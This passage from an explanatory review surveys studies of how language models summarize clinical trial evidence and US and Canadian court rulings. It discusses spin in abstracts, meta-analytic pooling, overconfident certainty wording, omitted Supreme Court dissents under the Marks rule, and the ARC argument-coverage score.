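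Language models rated the summaries, and no parents or patients did. Spin had already affected these models' ratings, so the test shows that the summaries kept slant that other models respond to. It does not show how strongly the summaries would affect people.

### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to make the ratings more sceptical. One told the model whether the abstract contained spin, one gave it its own earlier verdict on that question, and one asked it to detect spin and rate the trial in a single answer. All three also told the model to treat abstracts with spin more sceptically. The table shows the gap in rated benefit for six of the models and the average for all 22.

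| Model | No warning | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

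The combined prompt worked best on average and brought five of the 22 models below the experts' gap of 0.71. It is also practical because nobody has to know in advance which abstracts contain spin. But a smaller gap does not prove that a model read the numbers more carefully. It may have lowered its ratings for whatever it labelled as spin, as instructed. AlpaCare overcorrected and rated the spun abstracts lower than the others.

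The results were weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin for this set. The average gap was 1.99 points without a warning, 1.05 with the correct label and 2.00 with the model's own label. The combined prompt helped less than it had on the cancer trials. GPT-4o may have left some spin in its versions, which would shrink every gap.

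Yun and colleagues measured the effect of these prompts only on ratings. They did not test asking a model to look for spin before it summarizes an abstract.

### Comparing a conclusion with its abstract

Spin often appears in an abstract's conclusion, while the results section above it still reports the null outcome. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Windisch, 2026) used this mismatch to find suspect abstracts. A model decides whether the trial met its primary outcome, first from the conclusion alone and then from the title and full abstract. If the answer changes from yes to no, the conclusion may be misleading.

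Windisch and a colleague independently labelled 250 cancer trials from seven leading journals, 146 as positive and 104 as negative. Each trial had two groups of patients and one primary outcome. OpenAI's o1, the best of the three models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion and 97% from the title and abstract. With the title and abstract, it changed its answer from positive to the correct negative for ten trials.

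| Problem in the conclusion | Trials |
|---|---|
| It omits the primary outcome. | 6 |
| It reports an improvement in the primary outcome for a subgroup. | 1 |
| It gives better secondary outcomes and a null primary one, without identifying which is which. | 1 |
| It names the better treatment, which was the control. | 2 |

The last two are false alarms, because a doctor would still learn which treatment did better and only the model confused the new treatment with the control. In a comparison group of ten negative trials that o1 had classified correctly from their conclusions, only one conclusion omitted the primary result for all patients.

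The method flagged 10 of the 104 negative trials (about 10%), far below the 60% estimate for spin. The samples differ, but the method also detects only conclusions that contradict the primary outcome result. It misses those that report the null result but exaggerate something else.

Windisch did not apply the same comparison to summaries, but researchers could. In the constructed heart trial, a model given only the version without the null result would probably classify the trial as positive, and giving it the full abstract would correct the error. This comparison would catch an omission that sentence-by-sentence checks miss.

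### Summaries for doctors, patients and payers

Another way to avoid a slanted abstract is to summarize the trial's entry in a public registry, where sponsors report results in a fixed format. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) did this for 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries per trial: one for healthcare providers, one for patients and one for payers, such as insurers. Williams prompted the models to use only the registry record and acknowledge missing data.

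One annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness.

| Dimension | What it covers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Claims that go beyond the trial data | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | Effect sizes, percentages and p-values | 2.29 |
| Selective reporting | Balance of positive and negative findings | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | Significance and confidence intervals | 2.73 |

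The other two dimensions, coverage of the outcomes and of the risks, scored higher than factual accuracy.

If no summary can score below 1, a mean of 1.55 for unsupported claims is possible only if at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest mark. By the same reasoning, a mean of 2.71 for selective reporting requires at least 71% to have received full marks. Most of the summaries therefore did not report selectively, although Williams concludes from that score that the models tended to present results in a favourable light. The larger problem was added material, such as an explanation of how a drug works that was not in the record.

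The study used a single annotator, so it can't show how far another reader would agree, and its sample of 51 summaries is small. The ranking of the dimensions is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

An automatic entailment model scored all 1,800 summaries. Its scores had a modest correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's overall marks but almost none (−0.06) with the marks for unsupported claims. Most sentences scored very low, with averages of 0.16 to 0.25 for the three summarizers, so the model may have given low scores to supported and unsupported sentences alike. Williams also gave the summarizers related research abstracts, which raised the average entailment score by only 0.0125. This gain has little practical meaning because it is so small and the score barely tracks unsupported claims, the main fault in the summaries.

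### Counting trials and pooling them

A summary of several trials of the same treatment has to combine their results as well as report them. The simplest method is to count how many trials found a statistically significant effect, but this weights small and large trials equally and treats "not significant" as "no effect". The standard alternative, meta-analysis, pools the trials' estimates and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

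In an invented example, five trials compare a drug with a placebo and measure the change in blood pressure. The standard error measures how imprecise each estimate is, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it.

| Trial | Effect (mmHg) | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 2.50 | −8.9 to 0.9 | 7% |
| B | −1.0 | 2.00 | −4.9 to 2.9 | 11% |
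| C | −3.0 | 2.00 | −6.9 to 0.9 | 11% |
| D | −2.0 | 1.25 | −4.4 to 0.4 | 28% |
| E | −2.5 | 1.00 | −4.5 to −0.5 | 43% |

In the most common form of pooling, a trial's weight w is one divided by the square of its standard error:

w = 1 / SE²

Pooled effect = Σ(w × effect) / Σw = −5.42 / 2.30 = −2.4

The standard error of the pooled effect is 1/√2.30, or 0.66, so its interval runs from −3.6 to −1.1. The trials hardly conflict, since all five estimated a reduction in blood pressure, and together they show that the drug lowers it by a small amount. But only trial E is significant by itself, so someone who just counts significant results would wrongly write that four of the five trials found no effect, or that the evidence is mixed.

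Suppose trial D had instead found that the drug *raised* blood pressure by 2.5 mmHg, with the same standard error. Trials D and E would then have significant effects in opposite directions. The pooled effect would be −1.1, with an interval from −2.4 to 0.2, which would describe neither trial well. A good summary would report the disagreement and discuss possible reasons, such as a different dose or sicker patients. It would also describe how well each trial was run, because a narrow interval does not correct for flaws in a study's design.

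### Early tests of synthesis

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether summarizers combine evidence in this way. Their medical data came from Cochrane, a non-profit that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the trials on a medical question. The models summarized the trial reports. A program called RobotReviewer then classified each summary by whether it reported a significant effect, and the researchers compared that classification with the review's meta-analysis.

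When DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the trial reports, some summaries changed from reporting an effect to reporting no effect, or the reverse, even though the order should make no difference. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was more consistent than most of the smaller models.

A summary should change when the balance of the evidence changes. DeYoung and colleagues took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the meta-analysis ought to give the opposite result. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result in 53% of cases, compared with 64% in the original test. The models also responded too weakly in a parallel experiment with film reviews, where the tone of the summary often stayed the same until most of the positive or negative reviews were removed.

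These medical figures are rough. RobotReviewer's classification matched the meta-analysis for only 68.6% of the summaries written by Cochrane reviewers, so some of the apparent errors in the models' summaries were probably RobotReviewer's mistakes.

As a remedy, DeYoung and colleagues had each model write five candidate summaries. RobotReviewer predicted the correct finding by a majority vote of the individual trials, and the system chose a candidate that agreed with the vote, or returned no summary if none did. For GPT-4, accuracy on the returned summaries stayed at 64%, although a score that counts both kinds of finding equally rose from 0.628 to 0.653. The system withheld a summary in 45% of cases.

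Declining to answer is sensible when a wrong summary could harm a patient, but the voting rule is unreliable. Because it relies on counting, it would select "no effect" in the blood pressure example and reject a correct summary. Selecting candidates by a pooled estimate would avoid this when the trials report enough data to calculate one.

### The same trials that the reviewers used

The best-controlled test of later models is the MedEvidence benchmark, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). It contains 284 questions based on the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model received the studies behind the finding, in full where possible and otherwise as abstracts. It had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, whether the effect was uncertain,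 or whether the data were insufficient. Human annotators had checked that the supplied studies contained enough information to answer each question.

DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of 24 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Random guessing would score 20%. The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Extra medical training did not help. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than those in use in December 2026.

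Accuracy depended heavily on whether the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study individually supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. Asking the models to grade each study's quality first did not remove the link between agreement and accuracy.

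Poor pooling could also produce this pattern. In the blood pressure example, four trials do not show an effect individually, but a review would correctly find one. A model that judges each trial separately would reach the wrong conclusion even if every trial were excellent. The split by agreement also depends on how DeepSeek V3 interpreted each study, so it partly sorts the questions by how difficult they are for that model.

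In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested models' scepticism more directly by reversing the factual claims in every abstract behind a meta-analysis and asking seven models for a conclusion. All seven wrote coherent but false conclusions, which scored about 1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 for each model's best result with genuine abstracts. These conclusions were arguably faithful summaries, since every source contained the false claim. A model asked only to summarize has no clear instruction to overrule its sources, which is also why summaries repeat the spin in them.

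### Agents that search for the evidence

People often ask a medical question without supplying trials, and an agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) finds the evidence itself. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared agents' answers with the conclusions of 268 recent Cochrane reviews. They split both texts into atomic facts and calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the answer is accurate and covers most of the review's conclusion.

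OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 with unrestricted search, but an agent can reach that score partly by finding the review and copying its conclusion. When Jung and colleagues blocked access to the reviews, its score fell to 0.337, still the highest of the eight systems in the main test. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model they added later, scored 0.411 under the same restriction.

Depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions contradicted the review at least once. In 18 of the 20 activity logs examined, the agent made errors when combining the evidence, such as overstating a "very uncertain" result or inventing an effect size. Only six logs showed search errors. Even with access to the reviews, OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, contradicted them at least once in 50.8% of its answers, and Google's AI Overviews did so in 56.3%.

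These shares depend partly on the length of the answers. Two medical experts who labelled the same facts as supported, unsupported or contradicted also agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). Still, a tool that contradicts the best available review in about half of its answers needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Low certainty in confident words

Cochrane reviewers grade the certainty of the evidence with a system called GRADE and match their wording to the grade. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, tested whether agents keep this match. Four agents answered 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, three times each, and were free to find the reviews. They ran in October 2026 on open-weight models, which anyone can download: Muse Glimmer, Nemotron 3.5 Super, Qwen3.8 and Ornith 1.5. All four models were small enough to run on a single laptop,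 so the leading models might do better.

The agents missed the direction of the effect in only 3% to 7% of runs and missed the grade by more than one level in 2% to 4%. But their wording did not fit the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs. The next table breaks these failures down by grade for all four agents combined.

| Certainty of the evidence | Expected wording | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
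| Moderate | "probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "may" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "very uncertain" | 5% |

Most of the failing answers named an acceptable grade but described the effect in words that did not match it. For example, an agent might report low-certainty evidence but write that a treatment "makes little or no difference". A patient could easily remember only the unqualified statement. Of the answers with the wrong wording, 78% were too strong, or about a fifth of all runs.

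A possible reason for the low failure rate for very uncertain evidence is that a whole statement, "The evidence is very uncertain", is harder to lose in rewriting than the single word "may". Gumus did not test this explanation.

The marking is provisional because physicians had not finished reviewing Gumus's criteria by the end of November 2026. They had not yet decided whether "makes little or no difference" is too strong for low-certainty evidence. The model judge was also strict about synonyms and rejected "appears to" in place of "probably". A second judge from another model family failed 27.7% of answers, compared with 26.3% for the first, so the result does not depend on one judge, although both applied the same criteria.

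## Summaries of US Supreme Court opinions and the missing dissents

When a court ruling contains several opinions, a summary of only one can misstate the law even if it is faithful to that opinion. *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), the largest open collection of court rulings for testing summaries, pairs 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their official summaries. It can't be used to measure this error because the concurrences and dissents were removed.

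### How the test worked

An attorney employed by the Court writes each official summary, or syllabus, and the justices approve it, but it has no legal force. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schuette v. Coal. to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014) carries a note that it "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court". (The television producers who misreported the 2012 health care ruling were reading a syllabus.)

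For the experiment, Heddaya and colleagues used 6,683 cases whose syllabus has a separate section headed "Held:", and kept 622 of them for testing. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with two versions of Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model. One was the version as released, and the other was fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,455 of the remaining opinions and their syllabuses. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those in use in December 2026, so newer tests would be worth finding.

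There were also two sets of human-written summaries. Oyez, a free website, had one for every test case, and Westlaw, a commercial legal research service, supplied 156. Heddaya and colleagues rejected a third source, Justia, because its summaries copied large parts of the syllabuses.

The automatic scores measure how closely a summary resembles the syllabus. ROUGE counts shared words or sequences of words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning. Each F1 score below combines precision, the share of the summary that matches the syllabus, with recall, the share of the syllabus that the summary matches.

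| Summary | Average length (words) | ROUGE-2 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 447 | 23.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 19.2 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 13.2 | 59.9 |
| Mistral, as released | 126 | 7.0 | 54.0 |

Ranking the summaries by length gives almost the same order. The syllabuses averaged 750 words, so longer summaries had more chances to match them, and part of the fine-tuned model's lead may come from writing more.

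Longer opinions also tended to have longer syllabuses, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between opinion length and the length of the models' summaries was at most 0.18. The models' summaries of long rulings with many conditions were therefore little longer than those of short rulings, which probably makes qualifications easier to lose.

### What the law students preferred

Heddaya and colleagues also paid second- and third-year law students to read 57 opinions from 33 cases. For each opinion, the students read five summaries without knowing the source of each. These were the syllabus, the Oyez and Westlaw summaries, and the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and the fine-tuned Mistral. The students ranked the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities and counted the false statements in each.

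The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, especially for clarity. The official syllabuses did no better than the models on any of the four rankings. The fine-tuned Mistral roughly matched the syllabuses on these rankings, but the students found ten errors in its summaries, and about 20% of its summaries had at least one error. GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as Oyez and the syllabuses.

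The sample is too small to reliably detect differences of less than about half a rank. Ten errors in 57 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

The next table shows how well three automatic scores agreed with the students' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. G-Eval is a model judge built on GPT-4, and the last column uses its relevance score.

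| Quality ranked by the students | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes what is relevant | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leaves out what is irrelevant | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Clarity | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Legal style | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Word-matching scores correlated fairly well with completeness but had almost no correlation with clarity. None of these correlations covers factual errors. G-Eval also scored GPT-4 Turbo's summaries higher than the official syllabuses for consistency with the opinions (4.4 against 4.1 out of 5), although the students found the two about equally accurate. G-Eval's judge may have scored GPT-4 Turbo's writing higher because it was familiar, since both models come from the same family.

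### The errors

Heddaya and colleagues checked the summaries that students had flagged against the opinions. They published these examples:

| Model | Kind of error | Summary | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Fact | A man who applied to a law school was Black. | It strongly implies that he was white. |
| Mistral | Citation | *Sherbert v. Velelline* | *Sherbert v. Verner* |
| Mistral | Time | Police held a man incommunicado for five to seven days after he signed a statement. | He testified that this lasted until five to seven days after his arrest. |
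| Mistral | Earlier outcome | A trial court found the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional. | The trial court rejected all the prisoner's arguments. |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Legal analysis | The Court rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. | The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid. |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Background | An accounting regulator oversees the audits of public companies. | Its powers also cover matters such as hiring, promotion and ethics rules. |

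The last example is arguably incomplete rather than false. The summary in the flag example drops a qualification, which could mislead a lawyer. When a court assumes a point for the sake of argument, it leaves the point undecided. The Court ruled against the state anyway, but another state could still argue later that its interest in the flag was valid. Someone who read only the summary would think the Court had already rejected that argument.

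This error would barely change a word-matching score. In a 321-word summary, replacing "assumed" with "rejected" changes the share of single words that match the syllabus by at most 0.3 percentage points. Readers are also less likely to notice this error than a nonexistent case name.

### Why omitting a dissent costs nothing

The models in this test never received the dissents, so they could not summarize them. The syllabuses mainly summarize the majority opinion, so a summary could also score very well without indicating that the justices disagreed.

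The scoring even discourages mentioning a dissent, because a sentence about one would probably share fewer words with the syllabus than an equally long sentence about the majority opinion. Human-written summaries do sometimes include separate opinions. For example, Oyez's summary of *Hughes v. United States*, a 2018 sentencing case, describes both a concurrence and a dissent.

The law students who ranked the summaries judged whether each one had everything needed to understand "the facts, judgment and reasoning", but they did not have to check for the vote or the disagreement among the justices. None of the 5,455 examples used to fine-tune Mistral included a dissent in the input.

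This was a reasonable design for testing whether a model can write something like a syllabus. When a majority agrees on the reasons, a summary can omit the dissent and still state the binding rule, though readers won't learn how contested it was. But when no opinion has a majority, a separate opinion can determine what the law is.

### The Marks rule and a prisoner's sentence

When no opinion has a majority, courts applying the *Marks* rule treat the narrowest grounds for the result as the holding. Lower courts disagree about how to identify those grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* (2018).

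Some courts treat the narrower opinion as binding only if its reasoning is a logical subset of the broader opinion's, and otherwise follow only the specific result. Others compare the results and follow the opinion that decides the case on the narrowest basis, even if most of the justices rejected its reasoning.

*Freeman v. United States* (2011) divided the Court in this way. Federal guidelines recommend a range of sentences, and the commission that writes them sometimes lowers a range. The justices had to decide whether a prisoner could then seek a shorter sentence if he had agreed to a specific one in a plea agreement with the prosecution.

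| Justices | Can the prisoner seek a shorter sentence? |
|---|---|
| Kennedy and three others | Yes, if the sentence resulted from the old range |
| Sotomayor | Yes, but only if the plea agreement expressly used a guideline range to set the sentence |
| Four dissenters | No |

Suppose a model received only Kennedy's opinion and wrote this:

> The Supreme Court held that prisoners who agreed to a specific sentence may seek a shorter one if the original sentence resulted from a guideline range that has since been lowered.

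A summary that presents Kennedy's rule as the Court's would probably pass a faithfulness check against his opinion, but the Court did not adopt that rule. Most federal appeals courts treated Sotomayor's opinion as the holding, although the other eight justices disagreed with her approach.

Erik Hughes, who was serving 180 months for drug and firearm offences, asked for a shorter sentence after the commission lowered the ranges for certain drug offences. A federal appeals court refused because his plea agreement did not tie his sentence to a guideline range. The invented summary would have given him false hope. Five of the nine justices in *Freeman* (Sotomayor and the four dissenters) would have refused a prisoner in his position.

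The summary would have been a better practical guide in two other appeals courts. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hughes v. United States* that those courts found no controlling opinion in *Freeman* and adopted Kennedy's view as the most persuasive. But it would still have been wrong to write that the Supreme Court "held" his view.

The Supreme Court ruled in Hughes's favour in 2018 because the guideline range had been a basis for his sentence, but it did not settle how the *Marks* rule works. *Justices clarify when prisoners can benefit from sentencing-guidelines changes* (Marceau, 2018) quotes Justice Breyer as saying "I don't know what to say" about being asked to write a better rule.

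Since courts themselves disagree about which opinion controls, the safest summary reports the division and doesn't choose a winner:

Five of the nine justices ruled for the prisoner, but for different reasons. Four would allow such requests whenever the old range led to the sentence. Sotomayor would allow them only if the plea agreement expressly used a guideline range.

### Simpler summaries for the public

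An earlier paper, *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024), tested whether simplified summaries help people understand rulings. It used GPT-4 to rewrite the syllabuses of 15 well-known Supreme Court cases for a seventh-grade reader. GPT-4 first summarized the key arguments "from the perspective of the majority", then simplified that summary. The prompts also included an instruction to persuade the reader to agree with the ruling.

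Ash and colleagues added the instruction to persuade because earlier versions sometimes introduced counterarguments or commentary, and they wanted to present the Court's opinion faithfully. But that instruction also favors summaries that omit disagreement.

In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of about five cases, with each summary randomly chosen to be GPT-4's or Justia's. Readers identified the area of law correctly 96% of the time overall, with little difference between the two kinds of summary. With GPT-4 summaries, they identified the direction of the ruling, such as for or against unions, correctly about 80% of the time. Ash and colleagues call this an 11% increase over Justia, but they probably mean about 11 percentage points, since the overall average was 74%.

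This gain is larger than it looks, because guessing would score 50% on a question with two answers. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, the share who knew it rose from about 38% to 60%. Participants also found the GPT-4 summaries clearer and were more willing to share them, and perceived quality rose more among people without a college degree.

The survey did not test whether readers learned the vote, the limits of the ruling or the reasons for disagreement. Its question about the ruling's direction could even penalize a careful reader. In *Schuette*, the justices considered whether Michigan's voters could ban racial preferences in admissions to state universities. Participants had to say whether the judges favoured or opposed affirmative action, but according to the syllabus, the case "is not about the constitutionality, or the merits" of such policies.

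*Schuette* also had no majority opinion. SCOTUSblog's *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* records a vote of 6 to 2, and only two other justices joined Kennedy's opinion. Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result for a different reason, and Breyer for another. The next table compares the GPT-4 summary with Justia's *Schuette v. Coal. Defend Affirmative Action, Integration & Immigration Rights* (2014).

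| Qualification | Justia | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The Court had earlier rejected the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions plan but accepted its law school's more limited use of race. | Kept | Courts had said the university "couldn't use race" |
| The six justices gave three separate sets of reasons. | Kept | "The court said" |
| Breyer limited his reasoning to programs that consider race solely for the educational benefits of diversity. | Kept | Omitted |
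| Two justices dissented. | Omitted | Omitted |

GPT-4 summarized the earlier mixed result as one-sided, and a legal professional who read all the summaries was satisfied with their faithfulness. The syllabus gives each group's reasons separately, so the model may have had those reasons in its input and merged them because of the prompt.

The summary of *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, has a similar fault. It says that the Court decided "to reverse the lower courts' decisions", but the Court reversed one judgment and affirmed two.

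Simplified summaries can keep a decision's limits. The GPT-4 summary of *Carpenter v. United States*, on police access to phone location records, describes the decision as "narrow" and lists several matters it does not cover. However, neither this summary nor those of *Bostock*, *Obergefell v. Hodges* (same-sex marriage) and *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (abortion) mention that any justice dissented.

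Ash and colleagues acknowledge that simpler summaries can lose nuances that matter to lawyers. That loss may be acceptable to a member of the public who wants to know who won. The survey can't show how much nuance is missing, but an added question about whether most of the justices had agreed on the reasons would have measured part of the loss.

### Newer tests

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a model all the opinions in a ruling and then score whether its summary preserves the vote and the disagreement. Three recent projects come close in different ways:

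- *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) draws on both the majority opinion and the dissent in 500 federal appeals decisions. It tests whether models answer legal questions consistently, not how they summarize the rulings.
- *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) includes a check for whether a summary implies consensus when opinions are split, but its sources are reviews.
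- *Gavel* (2026) tests summaries of US civil rights cases and focuses on 2025 filings, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Models may well have seen the older rulings and syllabuses in CaseSumm.

Researchers could test this directly by giving models complete rulings, including many without a majority opinion, and checking each summary for the vote, the reasons each group gave and the main point of the dissent. They would not need much new material, since SCOTUSblog's case pages already list the votes and who joined which opinion. The site's one-sentence holdings would be a poor answer key, though, because the one for *Schuette* doesn't indicate that the Court lacked a majority opinion. The scoring should also separate summaries that omit the division from those that attribute a plurality's reasons to the whole Court, since only the second error is a false statement.

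## Which parts of a legal argument summaries leave out

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, designed a score that checks each part of a court's argument separately. Unlike the word-matching scores in the CaseSumm test, it shows which parts a summary has left out. When they applied it to summaries of long Canadian court opinions, they found that models left out far more facts than they misstated and covered the court's conclusions better than its reasons.

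The study first appeared in May 2025. It used eight small open-weight models from 2024, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the models in use in December 2026.

### Argument roles

Elaraby and Litman used two collections in which annotators had labelled sentences by their role in the argument. The examples below paraphrase labelled passages.

| Field | Role | What it contains | Example |
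|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Issue | A legal question in the case | Two drivers claim damages from each other. |
| Law | Reason | The court's justification | The plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident. |
| Law | Conclusion | The ruling on the issue | The plaintiff bears 90% of the fault and the defendant 10%. |
| Science | Own claim | A claim that supports the authors' main argument | A new way to track moving surfaces has advantages over competing methods. |
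| Science | Background claim | Earlier research or established knowledge | Accurate modelling of human motion is still difficult. |
| Science | Data | Evidence for or against a claim | Hardware limits constrain the animation. |

### From arguments to a score

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits each important argument into atomic facts.
2. An entailment check removes any fact that the argument does not support. One argument stated that a father had applied "to have the mother cited for contempt for denial of access". GPT-4o extracted the false statement that he had applied for denial of access, and the check deleted it.
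3. A model judge compares each remaining fact with the summary and returns "supported", "missing" or "not factual". The last verdict means that the summary contradicts or misrepresents the fact.

Let δ(f, S) be 1 if summary S supports fact f, and 0 if the fact is missing or wrong. The score for one argument r is the share of its facts that the summary supports:

ARC_role(r, S) = (1 / |F_r|) × Σ δ(f, S)

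Here F_r is the set of facts in the argument, |F_r| is their number, and the sum runs over all of them. The score for the whole summary is the average over the set R of important arguments:

ARC_score(S) = (1 / |R|) × Σ ARC_role(r, S)

### A ruling on fault, scored by hand

Suppose a model wrote this summary of the ruling about the two drivers:

> Two drivers claimed damages from each other after a collision that cost each of them more than the insurance deductible. The court found both drivers at fault and held that the plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident.

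| Argument | Fact | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The damage to each car exceeded the insurance deductible. | 1 |
| Issue | Each driver claims damages from the other. | 1 |
| Conclusion | Both drivers were at fault. | 1 |
| Conclusion | The plaintiff's share of the fault was 90% and the defendant's 10%. | 0 |
| Reason | The plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident. | 1 |

Score = (2/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) / 3 = 0.83

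Who pays depends on the missing fact, which is how blame was divided. If each driver lost $10,000 and the plaintiff was 90% at fault, the plaintiff would owe $9,000 and recover $1,000, for a net payment of $8,000. A reader who assumed equal blame would think the two claims cancelled out.

A summary that kept the 90% and left out the insurance deductible would also score 0.83, because the formula gives both facts the same weight. In a ruling with ten important arguments, losing the split would cost even less:

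Score = (9 × 1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.95

Mean scoring has the same weakness in faithfulness checks. The number of facts in an argument also affects the score. In the short example, leaving out the reason would lower the score twice as much as leaving out the split, only because the reason contains a single fact.

### A few sentences in a long opinion

The legal collection contains 1,049 opinions from CanLII, a free Canadian legal database. Argumentative sentences make up only 7.66% of the text, or roughly 340 words of an average 4,382-word opinion, but 66.51% of the summaries legal experts wrote. The scientific collection contains 40 computer graphics papers, in which 74.14% of the text is argumentative. Annotators had also rated how relevant each sentence was to a summary, and Elaraby and Litman counted only the arguments in sentences with the top rating.

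A model therefore has to find a few important passages in an opinion, while in a paper it has to choose among many. The prompt specified only the summary's length and did not indicate what was important. For the opinions, that length matched the expert's summary.

The next table gives the scores and, for the opinions, the share of facts that were missing or wrong. The judge model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

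| Summary | Law: score | Law: missing (%) | Law: wrong (%) | Science: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.982 | – | – | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.725 | 27.8 | 3.2 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.722 | 28.7 | 3.1 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.710 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 33.1 | 3.3 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.639 | 36.5 | 4.2 | 0.740 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.608 | 40.4 | 3.7 | 0.697 |
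| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.545 | 45.1 | 5.7 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.539 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 0.628 |

In the best legal summaries, missing facts outnumbered wrong ones by about nine to one, so a faithfulness check would not have detected most of these failures.

The gap between models and people is harder to interpret. For the opinions, the important arguments are the ones in the expert's own summary, so that summary scores almost 1 by design. A second expert who chose different arguments would score lower. For the papers, annotators rated the sentences separately from the summaries, and the human score was only 0.813. The models could also use as many words as the longest of the three human summaries of each paper. The separate ratings and the word limit both narrow the gap for the papers.

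The models did no better on papers than on legal opinions when measured by the share of facts they missed. Qwen2.5 7B missed 34.7% of the facts in papers and 27.8% in opinions. The score averages over arguments, so it can stay high when most of the missed facts come from arguments with many facts. The evidence that legal opinions are harder to cover is therefore weaker than the evidence that omissions outnumber misstatements in both fields.

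Like MSumBench's key facts, a checklist taken from an expert's summary misses any qualification that the expert dropped. In one case, a court upheld a search warrant that relied on an unnamed informant, but accepted that the police could have supplied more information. The expert's summary records that the court found "substantial compliance" and upheld the warrant, but omits the court's reservation, so a model's score doesn't drop if it omits the reservation too.

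### Position and role

To find out which parts of a document the models had used, Elaraby and Litman repeatedly picked the source sentence that added the most word overlap with the summary. These sentences clustered near the beginning and end of the documents. Human summaries of the scientific papers draw on similar places, but expert summaries of the court opinions don't follow this pattern.

Elaraby and Litman also compared each opinion's score with the average position of its important arguments. For all eight models, scores tended to be lower when the arguments came later, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.21 across the 1,049 opinions. Squaring these correlations shows that average position accounts for only about 2% to 5% of the variation in scores. The average is a crude measure because an opinion with its arguments at both ends has the same average position as one with all of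 them in the middle. For the scientific papers, most correlations were not significant.

The role of an argument mattered as well. For each role, Elaraby and Litman calculated a bias score, which is higher when the summaries cover the role poorly:

β = (1 − ARC_role) / log(1 + p)

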